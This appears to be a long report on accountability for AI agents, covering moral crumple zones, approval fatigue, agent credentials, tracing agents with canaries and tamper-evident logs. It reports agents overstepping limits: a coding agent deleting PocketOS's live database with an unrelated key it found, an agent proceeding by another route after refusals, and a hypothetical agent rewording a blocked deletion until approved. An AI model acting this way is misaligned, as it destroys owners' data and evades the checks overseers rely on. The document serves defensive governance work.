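2. Programmers are losing control of what they make. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it from outside.
3. The environment in which a machine operates increasingly shapes its behaviour, and its makers can't predict that environment.
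4. Machines that must adapt have to learn while in use, so they will make mistakes while in use.
5. Human experts often can't supervise these machines, because the machine has better information, works too fast or would be too expensive to watch.
6. Society can't do without them, because simpler programs can't perform the same tasks.
7. There is therefore a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

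One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and that nobody could have predicted this delay.

Some of the premises fit the retailer's case badly. The language model behind an agent usually stays the same between releases, so the agent isn't learning by trial and error on the live database, although what it reads there affects its actions. The sixth premise is false in this case, because an administrator or a short script can delete old test data. Matthias had in mind tasks like exploring other planets, or diagnosing cancer where there is no experienced pathologist.

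A more general reply is that people are accountable for choosing to deploy an unpredictable system. Somebody at the retailer decided to run a program whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict and to let it delete live tables, even though nobody decided to delete the customer table. People had complete control over the decision to run it with that access. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point".

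A manager or a court would mostly want to know why the agent could reach live data, who tested it, and whether there was a backup. The owner didn't need to foresee this particular mistake to be answerable. According to the column in The Business Times, the law of negligence takes a similar approach, since it is enough to have foreseen the general kind of harm.

The reply doesn't close the gap completely. If the owner had tested the agent thoroughly and restricted its permissions, and it still did damage through a fault that no reasonable test would have found, she could justify her decisions and it would be unfair to blame her. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. The owner would still have been accountable in Bovens' sense, because she had to justify her decisions. Some harms may therefore be nobody's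 fault, but someone can always be required to explain them.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation that insists somebody must answer for a failure can end up blaming the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had little control over it. Elish compares the nearest human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

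Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that helped cool the reactor. The automatic safety systems started, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a different tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

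Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. She relies on a few famous accidents, so she doesn't show how common the pattern is.

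At the retailer, the employee who typed "remove unused test data" is the obvious scapegoat, because the log contains her name and her words. The owner could easily become another. If the retailer gives that title to a junior engineer who can't change the agent's permissions, it has only decided in advance whom to blame. Checking that candidates have enough control, knowledge and resources before naming an owner protects the owner as well as the customers.

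### Whether human approval solves the problem

Many companies try to keep a person in control by having the agent ask before it acts. This appears to answer both Matthias and Elish, because somebody sees each action and can refuse it. Matthias dismissed the idea in another footnote, arguing that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert to check it. This goes too far, since checking a task is often quicker than doing it, but checking still takes time. If the retailer's agent makes 400 requests a day and the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, she needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, nearly half her working day.

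People who face this many requests often stop reading them. NIST's 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns of this "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack on people who confirm their logins by phone, in which the attacker keeps sending login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. Agents that ask too often can similarly train people to click "allow" without thinking. NIST concludes that approval then undermines the accountability it was supposed to provide. The log shows that a named person consented, although she may not have read the request, and she could easily become the crumple zone.

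Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This figure proves little by itself, since most prompts are probably harmless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and partway through each session the research company running the study replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. At 30 seconds a request, the retailer's reviewer would reach her fiftieth prompt in 25 minutes.

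Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment from outside the company, found people more careful but still not reliable. When the software asked participants at run time, they approved 96 of the 238 actions (40 per cent) that went beyond what the agent should have been doing.

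Some users avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users give it even more freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so giving it more freedom isn't necessarily negligent. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking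 each step.

A person who refuses an agent's request may still not control what it does next. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit those refusals had set.

Approval seems to work better when people have fewer, clearer decisions to make. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that its agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans may need more correction, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people read them. IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, keeping each request short, and asking for a written justification when the risk is high. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether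 an action can be undone. The retailer's reviewer would probably pause at "permanently deletes 40,000 customer records from the live shop" but might well approve the same action written as a database command.

Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether it could be reversed and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles the safest 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. An engineer must approve the next 30 per cent. Humans handle the remaining 10 per cent, including security changes and releases to live systems, without the agent. With the same proportions, the retailer's reviewer would see 120 requests a day instead of 400 and could spend 100 seconds on each without working longer. Deleting a live table would presumably be one of the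 tasks that humans do without the agent.

A company that wants fewer permission prompts has to be careful about who decides which to drop. In the initial sample of 94 people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, letting users write their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking them at run time. Only 16 people were in the group that wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to have the owner set the rules, with help from people who know the systems, rather than leave them to each employee who uses the agent.

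### Signs of an owner in name only

A company can follow the whole procedure and still end up with an owner who does nothing. Several signs are visible before anything goes wrong:

- The register lists a department, a shared mailbox or somebody who has left.
- The owner can't say which systems the agent can change without asking an engineer.
- She needs someone else's permission to stop it.
- She found out about the last model update after it had taken effect.
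- She repeats the provider's assurances without checking them, as Carlos Abarca did at TSB.
- She is afraid to challenge the people who run the agent because she depends on them, as Terry Childs's supervisor was.
- She owns so many agents that she couldn't have looked at each of them this year.
- She approves nearly everything, within a few seconds.

IMDA suggests measuring the last of these by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long their reviews take. A low rejection rate may only mean that the agent works well, so the retailer could occasionally insert a harmless request that looks dangerous and see whether the owner stops it. It could also time how long she takes to switch the agent off when asked without warning.

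## Giving software its own identity and limited permissions

The agent's owner can answer for what it did only if people can tell its actions apart from everyone else's. If the retailer had not given the agent a service account and had let it use the login of the employee who types its requests, the log would list her as having deleted 40,000 customer records, and she would struggle to prove otherwise. An employee who really had deleted them could also blame the agent. Attribution means tracing an action to the program that took it and to the people behind that program, and nobody can identify the program from a log that lists only the employee's login.

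NIST observes that people now routinely give agents their personal and work passwords. It considers this especially damaging in finance and health care, where the parties must be able to prove afterwards who did what. Financial regulators faced this problem before language-model agents existed, because algorithms were already trading.

### How regulators identify trading algorithms

An investment firm in the EU or Britain must report its trades to a regulator. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), known as RTS 22, requires each report to identify the person or computer algorithm responsible. Field 57 covers the decision to buy or sell, and field 59 covers the execution, such as the choice of market. The regulation gives market abuse as the reason for this requirement. A regulator who sees the same identifying code on trades in forty shares can connect them, even if each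 trade looks innocent on its own.

The firm makes up an algorithm's identifier itself, subject to three conditions in Article 8, which the Financial Conduct Authority reproduces in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. The identifier must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy, whatever markets the algorithm trades in. The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version. It must also be unique over time, so the firm can't give a retired algorithm's identifier to a new one.

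A human trader's identifier combines a country code with a national number or, if there isn't one, the trader's name and date of birth, so it stays the same when the trader changes employers. An algorithm's identifier has meaning only within the firm that assigned it. Two firms that run the same software will report it under different codes, and a regulator has to ask the firm what a code refers to.

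Software supplied by another firm is harder to trace. *Transaction reporting* (2020), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority, covers a firm that executes a trade through another firm's algorithm. The buyer must report its own person or algorithm primarily responsible for using the supplier's algorithm, and must not enter the supplier's code for that algorithm. A supplier that is itself an investment firm files its own report containing that code. If the supplier is not an investment firm, the buyer's report stays the same, so the supplier's algorithm presumably appears in no report.

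The FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), made on 30 July 2026 and in force from 3 April 2028, rewrites these rules in Britain. It keeps the algorithm identifiers and the three conditions but moves them to fields 51 and 52. Where several people or algorithms contribute to a decision, the firm must use its own criteria to choose the one with primary responsibility. The FCA sensibly guards against owners in name only by adding that the person named should have some practical involvement, and that a senior manager with little involvement in individual trades may be the wrong choice.

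When one firm passes an order to another and leaves the reporting to it, RTS 22 requires the sender to pass on the identity of the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. The new British list of details to pass on omits that identity, which makes tracing harder because the FCA may have to ask the sender which algorithm decided.

The EU is also revising its transaction reporting rules. ESMA (2025) proposed amendments to RTS 22 in June, and A&O Shearman's *ESMA final report on the simplification of financial transaction reporting* (2026) describes a later recommendation for phased reform, which would reduce the burden on firms early on and restructure reporting in the longer term. Anyone building a system around fields 57 and 59 should therefore check the current numbering. A change to the technical standard alone would not remove the duty to identify algorithms, because that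 duty comes from the parent law, which is set out in ESMA's *Article 26 obligation to report transactions*.

The trading rules don't cover a retailer's database, but the retailer can apply the three conditions. It should give the agent a new version number after every significant modification (as described earlier), such as a new model or tool, so that an investigator can see which version deleted the table.

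### Six steps for an agent

No finished American guide to agents' identities exists yet. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) issued in February, including what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should outlast a single task, and how to link an agent's action back to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI), now links to a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. The centre plans to release further material there and take comments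 with no fixed deadline.

Companies do not have to wait for it, because NIST thinks existing standards can already handle many uses of agents, particularly inside a company that controls both the agent and the systems it reaches. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security, lists several companies with similar requests for a unique credential for each agent, limited authorisation and very fast revocation. The retailer could proceed as follows.

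1. Register the agent before anybody gives it access. The entry should record its name, version, provider, purpose, owner and deputy, and the systems it may reach.
2. Issue it a credential that no person or other agent uses. If the retailer runs ten copies at once, each copy needs its own, just as each administrator needs a personal login.
3. Tie each task to people. The register supplies the owner, and the credential for the task should name the employee who requested it.
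4. Restrict what the agent can do and for how long. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe "just-in-time" access, which begins when a task needs it and ends with the task. Between tasks the agent has no access to lose or misuse.
5. Review the permissions regularly and after every change of version. The owner should compare what the agent used with what it was free to use, and remove the rest.
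6. Revoke the credential when the agent retires, when its owner leaves without a successor, or when it misbehaves. The retailer should rehearse this, because an agent can run hundreds of commands while somebody looks for the right screen. It should also check that revocation reaches any access the agent has passed on to other programs.

Step 4 is the hardest. A manager can describe an administrator's job fairly well in advance, but Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. The retailer could start by giving the agent too little access and let it request more. Too little access is safer than too much, but every extra request adds to the consent fatigue described earlier.

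The number of identities makes step 5 difficult. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, and elsewhere in the same paper mention ratios as high as 144 to 1. These counts include every service account and access key, not only AI agents, and they vary too much to rely on. But even at 80 to 1, a company with 1,000 employees would have 80,000 machine identities, too many for any team to review by hand. Expiry dates help more than reviews here because nobody has to remember a credential that expires by itself.

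### A token for the retailer's agent

Two existing standards cover most of steps 2 to 4. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access without sharing her password. She logs in to an authorisation server and approves what the program may do. The server then issues the program a token, a short digital record that the program presents with each request. The database checks the issuer's signature, the permissions and the expiry time before carrying out the request.

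The server must also verify that the program asking for a token is the clean-up agent. Software that implements the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) checks a running program's surroundings, such as the machine it runs on, and issues the program a cryptographic identity that other systems can verify. Once the server has used this identity to confirm which program is calling, OAuth establishes what that program may do and for whom.

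For the clean-up, the retailer's server might issue the following token. Apart from `owner`, the field names are standard ones.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Retailer's authorisation server | Identifies the issuer, whose signature the database checks |
| `sub` | Employee 2291 | Identifies the person who requested the clean-up |
| `act` | Clean-up agent, version 3.2, copy 7 | Identifies the program acting for her |
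| `owner` | Head of database operations | Identifies who answers for the agent |
| `aud` | Test database | Names the only system that should accept the token |
| `scope` | List tables; delete tables | Sets out the permitted actions |
| `iat` | 14:00 | Gives the time of issue |
| `exp` | 14:15 | Gives the time of expiry |
| `jti` | 8C41-07 | Gives a serial number that the log can quote |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent's key | Stops anyone without that key from using a stolen token |

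With this token, the agent could still confuse the two databases, but the live database would reject its command because `aud` names only the test copy. The log would record the employee and the agent separately, so nobody could mistake one for the other.

The token would give less protection if the old test data were in the live database. It would have to allow table deletions there, and that permission would cover the customer table too. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe permissions in more detail. The retailer could use it to allow deletion only of tables whose names begin with "test", provided its staff had named tables consistently.

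Agents also hand work to other agents. NIST mentions another specification in development, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to pass the original authorisation from agent to agent and reduce the permissions at each step. Without something like it, a helper program might receive the clean-up agent's full access just to count rows.

Even a well-designed token controls only single actions. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved. An agent with permission to read customer addresses and permission to send email can leak the addresses without exceeding either permission. Whoever grants an agent's permissions therefore has to consider them together.

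### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*) through a credential that had none of these restrictions. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them.

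The agent had found an access key in a file unrelated to its task. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created the key only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the same key could delete storage. Railway largely accepts this. Abdelwahab's article for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway offered narrower keys but did not make it obvious which to choose, so PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind, which covers everything in an account.

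The key also did not expire soon after its original use, and it did not identify the program presenting it. Railway's system treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a developer or a deployment script. NIST's post points out that such keys don't prove identity, since anybody who holds one can use it.

Customers who deleted storage through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but when a program such as the agent sent the same instruction directly, Railway deleted the storage immediately. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

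Crane wrote that the request deleted the backups. Railway's Abdelwahab says that it made them look unavailable on screen, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Railway did recover the data, which supports its claim that copies survived, though PocketOS still had an outage. Each company had reason to emphasise the other's mistakes.

Giving the agent its own narrow credential would not have been enough to prevent this. The agent could have held a valid token for the staging system and still picked up the old key, and NIST warns that agents with strictly limited permissions may look for abandoned credentials. The retailer therefore needs to search for stray keys before it gives an agent access to its files. It could also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can't read those keys. An expiry date on the domain key might have made it useless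 by the time the agent found it.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. This is probably its most valuable change, because the delay works no matter who holds the key or what they intended. Railway also recommends a newer connection for agents, with a browser login, short-lived tokens and access only to the projects the user selects. Abdelwahab claims that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did its damage by going around the tools Railway had designed to be safe.

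### Separating duties between programs

Separate identities let the retailer apply separation of duties to software. It could have one agent propose each deletion and another approve it, and configure the database to refuse any deletion that a different account hasn't approved. The agent that deletes also shouldn't be able to issue tokens, widen its own permissions or edit the log.

Separate accounts don't guarantee separate judgement. If both agents run on the same model, they may misread a table name in the same way. Take two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faulty commands. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If each misses a proportion *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the proportion that both miss is

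*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. Of 1,000 faulty commands, 55 would get past both, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. If the proposing agent misses a fault, the other reviewer has a 55 per cent chance of missing it too.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure for two copies of a model could be lower or higher. The retailer could estimate it by testing both agents on the same planted faults and counting how many both miss.

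A much worse reviewer can be more useful than a second copy if it makes different mistakes. If a checker missed half of all faults, but did so independently of the agent, the combined figure would fall to 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. A crude fixed rule might achieve that, such as refusing to delete any table that a customer order has used in the past week. A human reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, testers failed to refuse 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. A reviewer that inattentive would leave 8.6 per cent of faults uncaught even if her errors were independent of the agent's, which is worse than the second copy.

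### Tracing an agent from outside

All of this works inside one organisation, but an outsider sees only the traffic that reaches its own systems. The NCCoE's initial project does not cover agents from untrusted outside sources. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked in 2026, it detected and contained the intrusion but had no standard way to find out whose agent was responsible. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in a test it was running. Nobody established that OpenAI's agent was behind the attack until the two investigations connected.

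*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim in such cases knows what the agent did, but only the vendor that hosts the agent's language model has logs linking every call to a customer account. The vendor, however, doesn't know which session caused the harm. The paper proposes matching the victim's evidence to the vendor's logs with a canary, a piece of distinctive content that somebody plants for the agent to read.

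1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places canaries where the agent will come across them.
2. It notes when the agent read them, and sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A vendor with matches ranks them, and either acts on them itself, for example by suspending an account, or returns them to the authorised body for investigation.

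Suppose the retailer's agent malfunctions and floods a supplier's ordering system with requests. The supplier could report this to an authorised body and include an invented reference code in one of its replies. If the agent passes that reply to its model, the code appears in the vendor's log under the retailer's account. The vendor can then warn the retailer or stop the agent.

A plain code of this kind works very well when the operator isn't trying to hide. In tests where nothing filtered the agent's input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation or a server's response. The placement matters because ordinary processing can lose codes, for instance when the agent summarises a web page before reading it.

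A criminal can remove codes by having another program rewrite everything before it reaches the model. To handle this, the researchers use canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Each is common on its own, so the authorised body secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor reports a match only if a session contains enough of them. The following results are for sets of five canaries, where a match required three in conversations and four in the other two settings.

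| Setting | Found when nobody interferes | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the criminal knows the whole list and alters every item on it that appears. This defeats the method in most conversations when there are five canaries, but with nine the vendor still found 84.7 per cent of them, and the rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which an agent running a scam would probably need. The criminal can also discard every session that contains too many items from the list, but at strict settings this meant discarding 84 per cent of harmless conversations and 46 per cent of harmless web pages.

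The false matches are a more serious weakness. If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5 per cent would produce 150 innocent matches alongside the guilty one. A stricter setting, which requires the vendor to find six of nine canaries, cuts the rate to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 innocent matches, but finds only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. A match can give investigators somewhere to start, but it can't justify suspending an account by itself, so Chocron and colleagues want the vendor to review matches before it acts.

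The tests also make the method look somewhat better than it is. A model generated all the conversations, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the canaries easier to detect. The protocol can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on his own hardware, and it depends on the authorised body guessing where the agent will look next.

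A law could instead require every agent to display its owner's identifier wherever it goes. That would be simpler and would produce far fewer false accusations, at least among people who obeyed it. But every website would then be able to see who had sent the agent, even when someone was using it to read about an illness or to look for a lawyer before leaving a spouse. Criminals would presumably forge the identifier or leave it off, so the loss of privacy would fall mainly on people who had done nothing wrong.

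Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol to avoid compulsory registration and constant disclosure. The search takes place inside the vendor, and the authorised body doesn't see unrelated sessions. They also recommend that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties and record each one. But the vendor has to store what its customers' agents read, and a search for canaries of meaning runs a classifier over every customer who was active at the time. This seems less intrusive than a permanent public identifier, as long as searches are rare and someone outside the vendor checks the requests.

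An outside trace also stops at the customer's account. In the supplier's case, it would lead to the retailer, which might have dozens of agents on the same account. The retailer would then need its own register and tokens to determine which agent sent the requests, who asked it to and who owns it.

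## Keeping records that can serve as evidence

The token described earlier identifies the agent, the employee who asked for the clean-up and the owner. It doesn't show what the agent read before it acted, whether a rule had already stopped it once, or what the employee saw on her screen when she approved the command. A log of a human administrator's work can omit these details because her manager can ask her about them. An agent asked the same questions would only generate new text, so the retailer has to record in advance whatever an investigator would want to know.

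### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the useful information into activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used. The activity log should contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, everything the agent read, the model's written reasoning, and each action with its time and result. The documentation should include recent changes and the model's exact version and settings, so that investigators can try to reproduce the incident. For each tool, investigators need to know how the agent got access and what state the tool was in before and afterwards. At the retailer, that would include a list of the tables in the live database before the clean-up began.

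Some of this evidence disappears quickly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that manipulated content may exist only before or during a run. The same is true of honest mistakes. If somebody had labelled the customer table "old test data" and corrected the label that evening, only a copy of what the agent read at the time would explain the deletion.

The model's written reasoning could be very revealing, since it might contain the sentence "this is the test copy". But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. An investigator can use it to form a theory but needs the other records to test that theory.

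### What ordinary logs leave out

Logs designed for people mostly list completed actions. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer table at 14:02 and a rule blocks it. The agent asks a helper program whether anyone still uses the table, and the helper checks the wrong database and answers no. The agent tries again with a reworded request, and an employee approves it at 14:07. An ordinary log might contain only the deletion at 14:07. An investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had obtained approval properly or had kept asking until somebody gave in, and wouldn't know that the helper was involved.

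Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, find that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs as stages that an auditor can identify. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined three collections of data that researchers use to test agents' security and found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs, 6 of 483 and 2 of 571. All three collections recorded the order of events but lacked real timestamps. In the largest, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody could have approved anything. These are research tests, not company logs, but researchers can't validate a monitor that depends on approvals using data that contains none.

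An agent that retries a task, or resumes it after a crash, can also use a single approval several times (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). If an employee approved one deletion and the agent carried out two, a log that only linked each deletion to an approval would make both look authorised. The log therefore needs to count how many times the agent has used each approval.

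Long tasks create another gap. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software around it periodically replaces older messages with a summary. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of the limits that users had set. The retailer's employee might have typed "remove unused test data, but leave anything with customer names in it". If the summary left out the part about customer names, someone reading only a log of commands might conclude that the agent had ignored her, even though that instruction had disappeared before the model chose what to delete.

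To test how much such gaps matter, Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 agent runs and checked which logs made it possible to trace the trouble to the step that caused it. A log of tool calls was enough in 20 runs, and a standard trace of the agent's activity in 13. Their own format, which also records what enters and leaves the model's working text and memory, was enough in 118. They chose the faults and designed the format to catch faults of that sort, so it would probably do worse on unplanned ones. Still, the poor results for the ordinary logs suggest that a list of commands may not be enough.

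### The five conditions

Nian and colleagues derive one condition from each part of what an auditor must be able to conclude: that an action happened in certain circumstances, that it did or didn't comply with a stated rule, that particular people or programs were responsible, and that nobody has altered the evidence.

The first condition, action recoverability, is that the record lets somebody reconstruct the actions that matter, such as database commands, approvals and hand-offs. It has two measures. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. If the agent took 200 relevant actions last week and its log contains 190, then

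coverage = 190 ÷ 200 = 0.95.

Record fidelity is the average share of the required details that survive for each recorded action. The retailer might require eight: the time, the agent's version, the person who asked, the system, the command, the table, the result and the approval. If every entry lacks the result and the approval, then

fidelity = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

The log holds 1,140 of the 1,600 details it should, or about 71 per cent. The retailer can't calculate coverage from the agent's log alone, because a log doesn't list what is missing from it. It needs a count of the 200 actions from another source, such as the database's own log. Coverage also gives every action the same weight, so a log that omits one harmless search scores the same as one that omits the deletion of the customer table.

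Lifecycle coverage measures how much of the circumstances a record shows. An auditor divides a run into phases, such as planning, a blocked attempt, a retry and an approval, and calculates the share that the record shows. If it shows nine of ten, the figure is 0.9. Nian and colleagues add a second measure, the gap burden, because the missing phase could be one step long or a thousand. A missing approval at the retailer might be a single step, while a helper program's unrecorded work could run to hundreds. Neither measure can distinguish an approval that nobody gave from one that nobody recorded. The retailer can avoid this ambiguity by having its software write an entry for every deletion that went ahead without approval.

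Policy checkability is the condition that the record contains enough to decide whether an action broke a rule. The possible answers are yes, no and undecidable. Suppose the retailer has ten rules for its agent, and four of them require a person to approve something first. Its log has no field for approvals, so those four are undecidable, and

decidability = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant log entry lacks a detail that a rule depends on, the rule stays undecidable however many entries there are. The proof is short and they call the result shallow, but it is useful in practice because it shows that the retailer should write its rules first and derive the log's fields from them.

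The decidability condition covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "no deletion without prior approval". The agent violated an instruction to remove only unused test data, which a machine can't check because someone has to judge what counts as unused. A company could therefore score 1.0 on decidability and still have a log that doesn't settle whether its agent followed instructions. The retailer could partly fix this with a checkable rule, such as the one suggested earlier against deleting tables that a recent order has used.

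Attributing responsibility for an action requires a complete chain from whatever carried it out back to whoever started it. For a deletion, the chain might run from the database tool to the agent to the employee. If the log contains the whole chain for 160 of 200 such actions, attribution completeness, the share of actions with a whole chain, is 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8. If another 30 entries stop at the agent and the remaining 10 actions are missing from the log, the average chain has (160 × 3 + 30 × 2) ÷ 200 = 2.7 of its 3 links.

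This measure could mislead a manager who takes "responsibility" literally. The chain ends with the employee who typed the request, so even a perfect score could leave her in the moral crumple zone described earlier. Shah and Kathrotia rightly distinguish tracing a technical failure from assigning legal or organisational responsibility. The retailer also needs its register of owners and its records of who granted which permissions.

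The remaining condition, evidence integrity, is that people can rely on the record not to have changed. Nian and colleagues grade it on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What it means for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An administrator can edit an entry without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only | The system refuses to delete or reorder entries, but nothing ties their contents together |
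| 2 | Hash-chained | An edit breaks a mathematical link between entries |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can check the record without relying on the retailer's system |

The other conditions depend on this one, since even a complete log is weak evidence if its keeper could have altered it. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable only if it reaches a minimum on each of seven measures, so a high score on one doesn't make up for a low score on another. If the retailer set the minimum at 0.9 for every share, its log would pass on action coverage and fail on fidelity, decidability and attribution. Nian and colleagues don't suggest minimums, so a company can choose ones it already meets.

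### Building a hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. If each log entry's code also depends on the code before it, the log becomes tamper-evident, meaning people can detect later changes.

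*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple working version. For every entry, the program joins the contents to the previous entry's code, calculates the SHA-256 hash of the result and stores that hash as the new entry's code. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous code. The retailer's log might look like this, with invented codes that are much shorter than real ones.

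| Entry | Contents | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, agent tries to delete customer table; rule blocks it | GENESIS | a31f |
| 2 | 14:04, helper program reports that table is unused | a31f | 7c90 |
| 3 | 14:07, employee 2291 approves deletion | 7c90 | e2b4 |
| 4 | 14:07, agent deletes customer table | e2b4 | 51d8 |

Suppose an engineer wants to hide the helper's mistake and changes "unused" to "in use" in entry 2.

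1. An auditor runs a program that recalculates each code from the start. Entry 1 gives a31f, as it should.
2. Entry 2 now gives 0b6e, but the log contains 7c90. The program reports a mismatch at entry 2.
3. If the engineer anticipates this and replaces 7c90 with 0b6e, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still contains 7c90 as its previous code.
4. He can correct entry 3 as well, but that changes its own code, so he has to redo entry 4 too. The last code is now something other than 51d8.

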